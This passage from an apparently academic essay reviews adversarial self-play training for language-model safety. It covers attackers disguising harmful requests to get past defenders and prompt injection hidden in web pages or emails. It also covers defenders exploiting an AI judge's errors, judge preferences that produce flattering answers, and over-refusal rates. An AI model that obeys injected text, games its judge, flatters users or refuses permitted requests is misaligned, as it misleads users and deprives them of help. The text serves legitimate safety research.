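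The researchers should also repeat the training with people assigned to groups at random. Models trained on random groups would still differ from one another, and users might be happier simply because they had more answers to choose from. Only an improvement beyond the one from random groups would show that the models had learned what different groups want.

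## Whether training a population would be safer

Safety is a separate reason for developers to consider populations, and the lesson from game-playing AI is more likely to apply here. Attackers and defenders in safety training react to each other, as StarCraft players do, whereas two models answering the same prompt don't. An attacker model writes a prompt meant to make a defender model misbehave, and the defender reads it before answering. In a longer exchange, the attacker can also read the answer and adapt.

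A cycle in this game would show up as forgetting. The defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker switches to another, and the defender loses its resistance to the first kind while learning to resist the second. The attacker can then return to the first kind.

The rules of the game don't force defenders to cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, neither player sees the other's move before choosing, and every fixed choice loses to another. A defender sees each prompt before answering, so a single defender could in principle give the best answer to every prompt, and no attacker would gain by switching. If defenders cycle, the likely cause is a limit on what they learn and retain, and only experiments can show how serious that limit is.

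### Self-play with one model

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train one model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. The defender answers the rewritten requests without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate model judges whether each answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The defender loses points for refusing a harmless request, so it can't win by refusing everything.

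The table compares Qwen2.5-14B trained through self-play with the same model trained on a fixed set of attacks. Two versions were also trained to imitate the original model's answers, to preserve conversational ability. The last column is the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
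| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and imitation | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and imitation | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

With imitation, the two methods took about the same time to train on a smaller Llama model, so extra computing probably doesn't explain the gap between the last two rows. On another set of disguised requests, the two methods did about equally well, each letting through about 10%. An automated attacker that plans over several turns still succeeded against the self-play model 66% of the time, compared with 76% against the original.

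These results favour a changing opponent over a fixed one, but they don't show that several opponents are better than one, because the attacker was always the current model.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, add a memory of past failures. One model again plays both roles in their method, Safety Self-Play (SSP), and an AI judge rates each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (a complete failure). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4, and the defender's is one minus that. When the defender does badly, the attack goes into a pool for later practice, and when the attacker does badly, its goal goes into another. The priority of a stored item is

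(1 − r) + c × √(ln N / (n + 1)),

where r is its latest reward, n is how often the model has practised on it, N is the number of items in the pool and c is a constant. The model therefore returns most often to cases that it still fails or has rarely revisited, and an item leaves the pool once its reward is high enough. This keeps old attacks in play without storing old attackers.

Before training, six published attack methods succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 39% to 95% of the time. After SSP, they succeeded 1% to 3% of the time, averaging 2.0%. The average was 5.1% without replay and 4.2% with replay but without the priority rule. Using separate models for the attacker and defender gave the highest average, 6.2%, so splitting the roles did not help here.

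The model became safer but somewhat less capable. Its score fell from 91.6% to 87.2% on school mathematics and from 79.5% to 72.6% on a broad test of knowledge. It also refused 25% of the safe prompts in a test of over-refusal. With four other defences, the refusal rate was between 30% and 36%, but the comparison doesn't include the untrained model.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge. It uses three separate models, an attacker, a defender and an evaluator, and updates them in turn. The defender earns −1 for an answer the evaluator labels unsafe, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe, helpful answer. The evaluator learns from the majority verdicts of several other models. After ten rounds with Qwen3-14B, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on one benchmark and from 31.5% to 4.6% on another. Scores on four tests of reasoning, coding and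 following instructions changed by less than one point. The experiments that remove parts of the method concern only the attacker, so they don't show whether the defender needed all three roles.

### Many opponents against one

Safety methods often pair one attacker with one defender, as *MAGIC* (2026) and *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) do. Training against several defenders seems to help attackers. Tan and colleagues' attacker did better against all three test models after training this way than after training against one defender.

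In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained an attacker against many defenders. This took about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

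Researchers disagree about whether a single defender can keep attacks varied if it learns alongside the attacker. In Self-RedTeam, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% when both learned through self-play. But *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that attacks narrowed either way. Near the end of training, 83% to 88% of attacks shared an opening when the defender was learning, and 80% to 92% did when it was frozen. The result comes from one run per setting, and each defender update was short. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses a similar set-up, in which the attacker trains for two rounds for every defender round and is rewarded only for success. A defender that learns this slowly may put too little pressure on the attacker to change.

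Two experiments compare defenders trained with and without past opponents. Both concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) worry about the kind of cycle described above. Their method, ARLAS, trains the agent against attackers drawn at random from all earlier versions, while the attacker trains against only the latest agent. Averaged over several test conditions, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 15% when the agent had trained against only the latest attacker. Against the strongest attacker, the figures were 34% and 41%.

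The other experiment separates the effects of old attackers and old defenders. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, kept up to four past versions of each role and tested every variant on the same 1,187 cases:

| Past opponents used in training | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 51.7% |
| Past attackers, for the defender | 28.0% | 52.2% |
| Past defenders, for the attacker | 27.6% | 52.7% |
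| Both | 26.4% | 54.1% |

Practice against old attackers stopped only six more attacks out of 1,187, though it should have helped a lot if forgetting were a serious problem. Using both kinds of past opponent stopped 25 more, but each variant comes from one training run, so chance could account for much of either difference.

The stored attackers had added little as opponents in training, but they helped far more as a source of training examples. Zhang and colleagues next had two stronger models complete tasks under attack from the stored attackers, then trained the defender to imitate 5,760 successful examples. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 0.2%. When the examples came from fixed attack templates instead, with the same two models and the same amount of data, 9.0% of attacks still succeeded. This experiment compared trained attackers with templates, not a population with a single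 attacker, so it doesn't show how many attackers a developer needs to store.

### Signs of forgetting

A direct test for forgetting is to pit new defenders against old attackers. In ARLAS, agents from later in reinforcement learning resisted earlier attackers at least as well as agents from the middle of training did. But those agents had trained against old attackers throughout, so we can't tell from this result what would happen without that practice.

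Wallace and colleagues compared attackers and defenders from different points in one self-play run. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every defender, which looks more like a ranking than a cycle. The attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist one strategy and recovered when the attacker found a new one, whereas a cycle would require old strategies to start working again.

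The benefit of replay in SSP is consistent with forgetting, but replay also gives the model extra practice on difficult cases. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether the model had once resisted the attacks that later succeeded.

### Exploiting the judge

Self-play also depends on the judge, and a better opponent doesn't correct the judge's errors. Liu and colleagues prove that if Self-RedTeam's basic game reaches an equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt scores at least zero, the score of a plain refusal. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium result can't be negative. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would send it and make the result negative, so no such prompt exists at equilibrium. But this guarantees safety only as the judge measures it. If the judge gives a harmful answer a high score, the equilibrium policy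 may give that answer.

Some evidence suggests that Self-RedTeam's gains don't come from exploiting one judge. When Liu and colleagues trained a second Qwen2.5-7B model with a different judge, it did better than the model trained with the original judge on eight of eleven measures, including several that the original judge scored. This evidence is limited because two AI judges can make the same mistakes.

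Training the judge alongside the other models adds a risk. The smallest evaluator in *TriPlay-RL* classified only 56% of test answers correctly after training, though the largest reached 98%. Tan and colleagues warn that an evaluator's errors may grow over successive rounds. *ARES* describes an imperfect reward model as a possible single point of failure, because the policy gives some unsafe answers that the reward model fails to catch. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* replaces scores with pairwise comparisons, partly in the hope of reducing exploitation of the judge's errors, but the judge can still prefer the wrong answer.

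The same problem affects equilibrium training on ordinary questions. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A flattering answer praises the plan, an accurate one explains the flaw, and an over-cautious one only recommends a professional adviser. The judge prefers the flattering answer to the accurate one because it is pleasant, the accurate one to the over-cautious one because it is useful, and the over-cautious one to the flattering one because it is less risky. If these three preferences are equally strong, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, so two thirds of its answers are bad.

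The result can be worse when the majorities are unequal. Suppose the judge prefers flattering answers to accurate ones 60% of the time, accurate to over-cautious 80% of the time, and over-cautious to flattering 55% of the time. In a three-answer cycle, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the policy gives the flattering answer 67% of the time, the over-cautious one 22% and the accurate one 11%. If the judge became even better at rejecting over-caution, the policy would give the flattering answer more often.

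Training against a population of opponents would not fix this, because the judge's preferences would be the same and training that worked perfectly would produce the same mixture. Reward training wouldn't reliably fix it either, since an evenly balanced cycle can leave the model with whatever proportions of responses it started with.

Random choice among answers is acceptable when each would be acceptable on its own, as with the three pieces of advice about a sprained ankle. It works poorly when some answers may be false or dangerous, because users can't tell which kind they have received and an attacker can try again. A harmful answer that appears 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent attempts. Randomness is more useful when predictability is dangerous, for example when choosing which of an agent's actions to inspect.

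Developers can also exclude some answers from the preference game. If a fact-check removed the flattering answer, the accurate one would beat the only remaining alternative, and the equilibrium policy would always give it. CoER uses a rule of this kind in training. A program checks whether the attack succeeded, and if it did, the defender gets the lowest possible reward, however well it completed the task. Such rules work only for faults that a check can detect, so a fact-check would not remove flattery that contained no false statement.

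### The burden of several audits

If a developer deploys several models, each needs its own safety audit. If each of five models has an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw that its audit misses, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is almost 10%. Attackers who can choose between the models will look for the weakest. Models that respond to one another also need testing as a group, since *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) found that tests of single agents could not reliably predict how a population would behave.

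This objection applies to deploying a population, not to training against one. ARLAS and CoER keep past opponents during training but produce a single defender. OpenAI likewise used GPT-Red's attacks to train one model, GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked it in a simulated test, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, the lowest rate among the OpenAI models that Wallace and colleagues compared. They did not train a version of GPT-5.6 against a less varied set of attacks, so the effect of the population is unknown.

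Deploying different models can also keep one model's flaw from affecting every user. How much this helps depends on how the developer combines them. If two models each miss 5% of attacks independently, 0.25% of attacks get through when both models must approve an action, but 9.75% work on at least one model when the attacker can use either. Real failures are unlikely to be independent when models share training data, a starting model or a judge. The nine defenders in the GPT-Red experiment did not all fail against the same attacks, so some protection seems possible, but developers would have to measure how much.

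### A comparison at equal compute

The existing experiments don't show whether training a population is worth the computing it takes. To find out, researchers could start from copies of one model and train defenders in three ways: against the latest attacker only, against a pool of past attackers, and against the latest attacker with replay of stored attacks. Each method would use the same total amount of computing, including what it takes to run and train the attackers. The researchers would repeat each method with several random seeds. To test whether diversity also helps after training, they could divide the same amount of computing among several defenders and deploy them together.

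Researchers would then freeze the defenders and train new attackers against each one from scratch, with equal budgets. The tests should also include types of attack that none of the defenders faced in training. Human judges who didn't know which method had produced an answer would decide whether it was harmful, since a defender could win by exploiting an AI judge. They would also rate answers to harmless requests, so that a defender couldn't win by refusing too much.

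Detecting a difference as small as the one in CoER, 28.5% against 26.4%, would take about 7,000 attacks on each defender for an 80% chance of a significant result. Testing every defender on the same attacks might reduce this number, but the repeated training runs would still be necessary to measure how much the results vary between runs.

The researchers should save attackers and defenders throughout training and test every attacker against every defender. If a later defender fails against an old attack that an earlier defender resisted, it has forgotten that defense. If this happened often when defenders trained against only the latest attacker, but rarely when they trained against a pool of past attackers, the case for keeping past opponents would be strong. If training on stored attacks prevented forgetting equally well, developers would not need to keep the models that wrote them.
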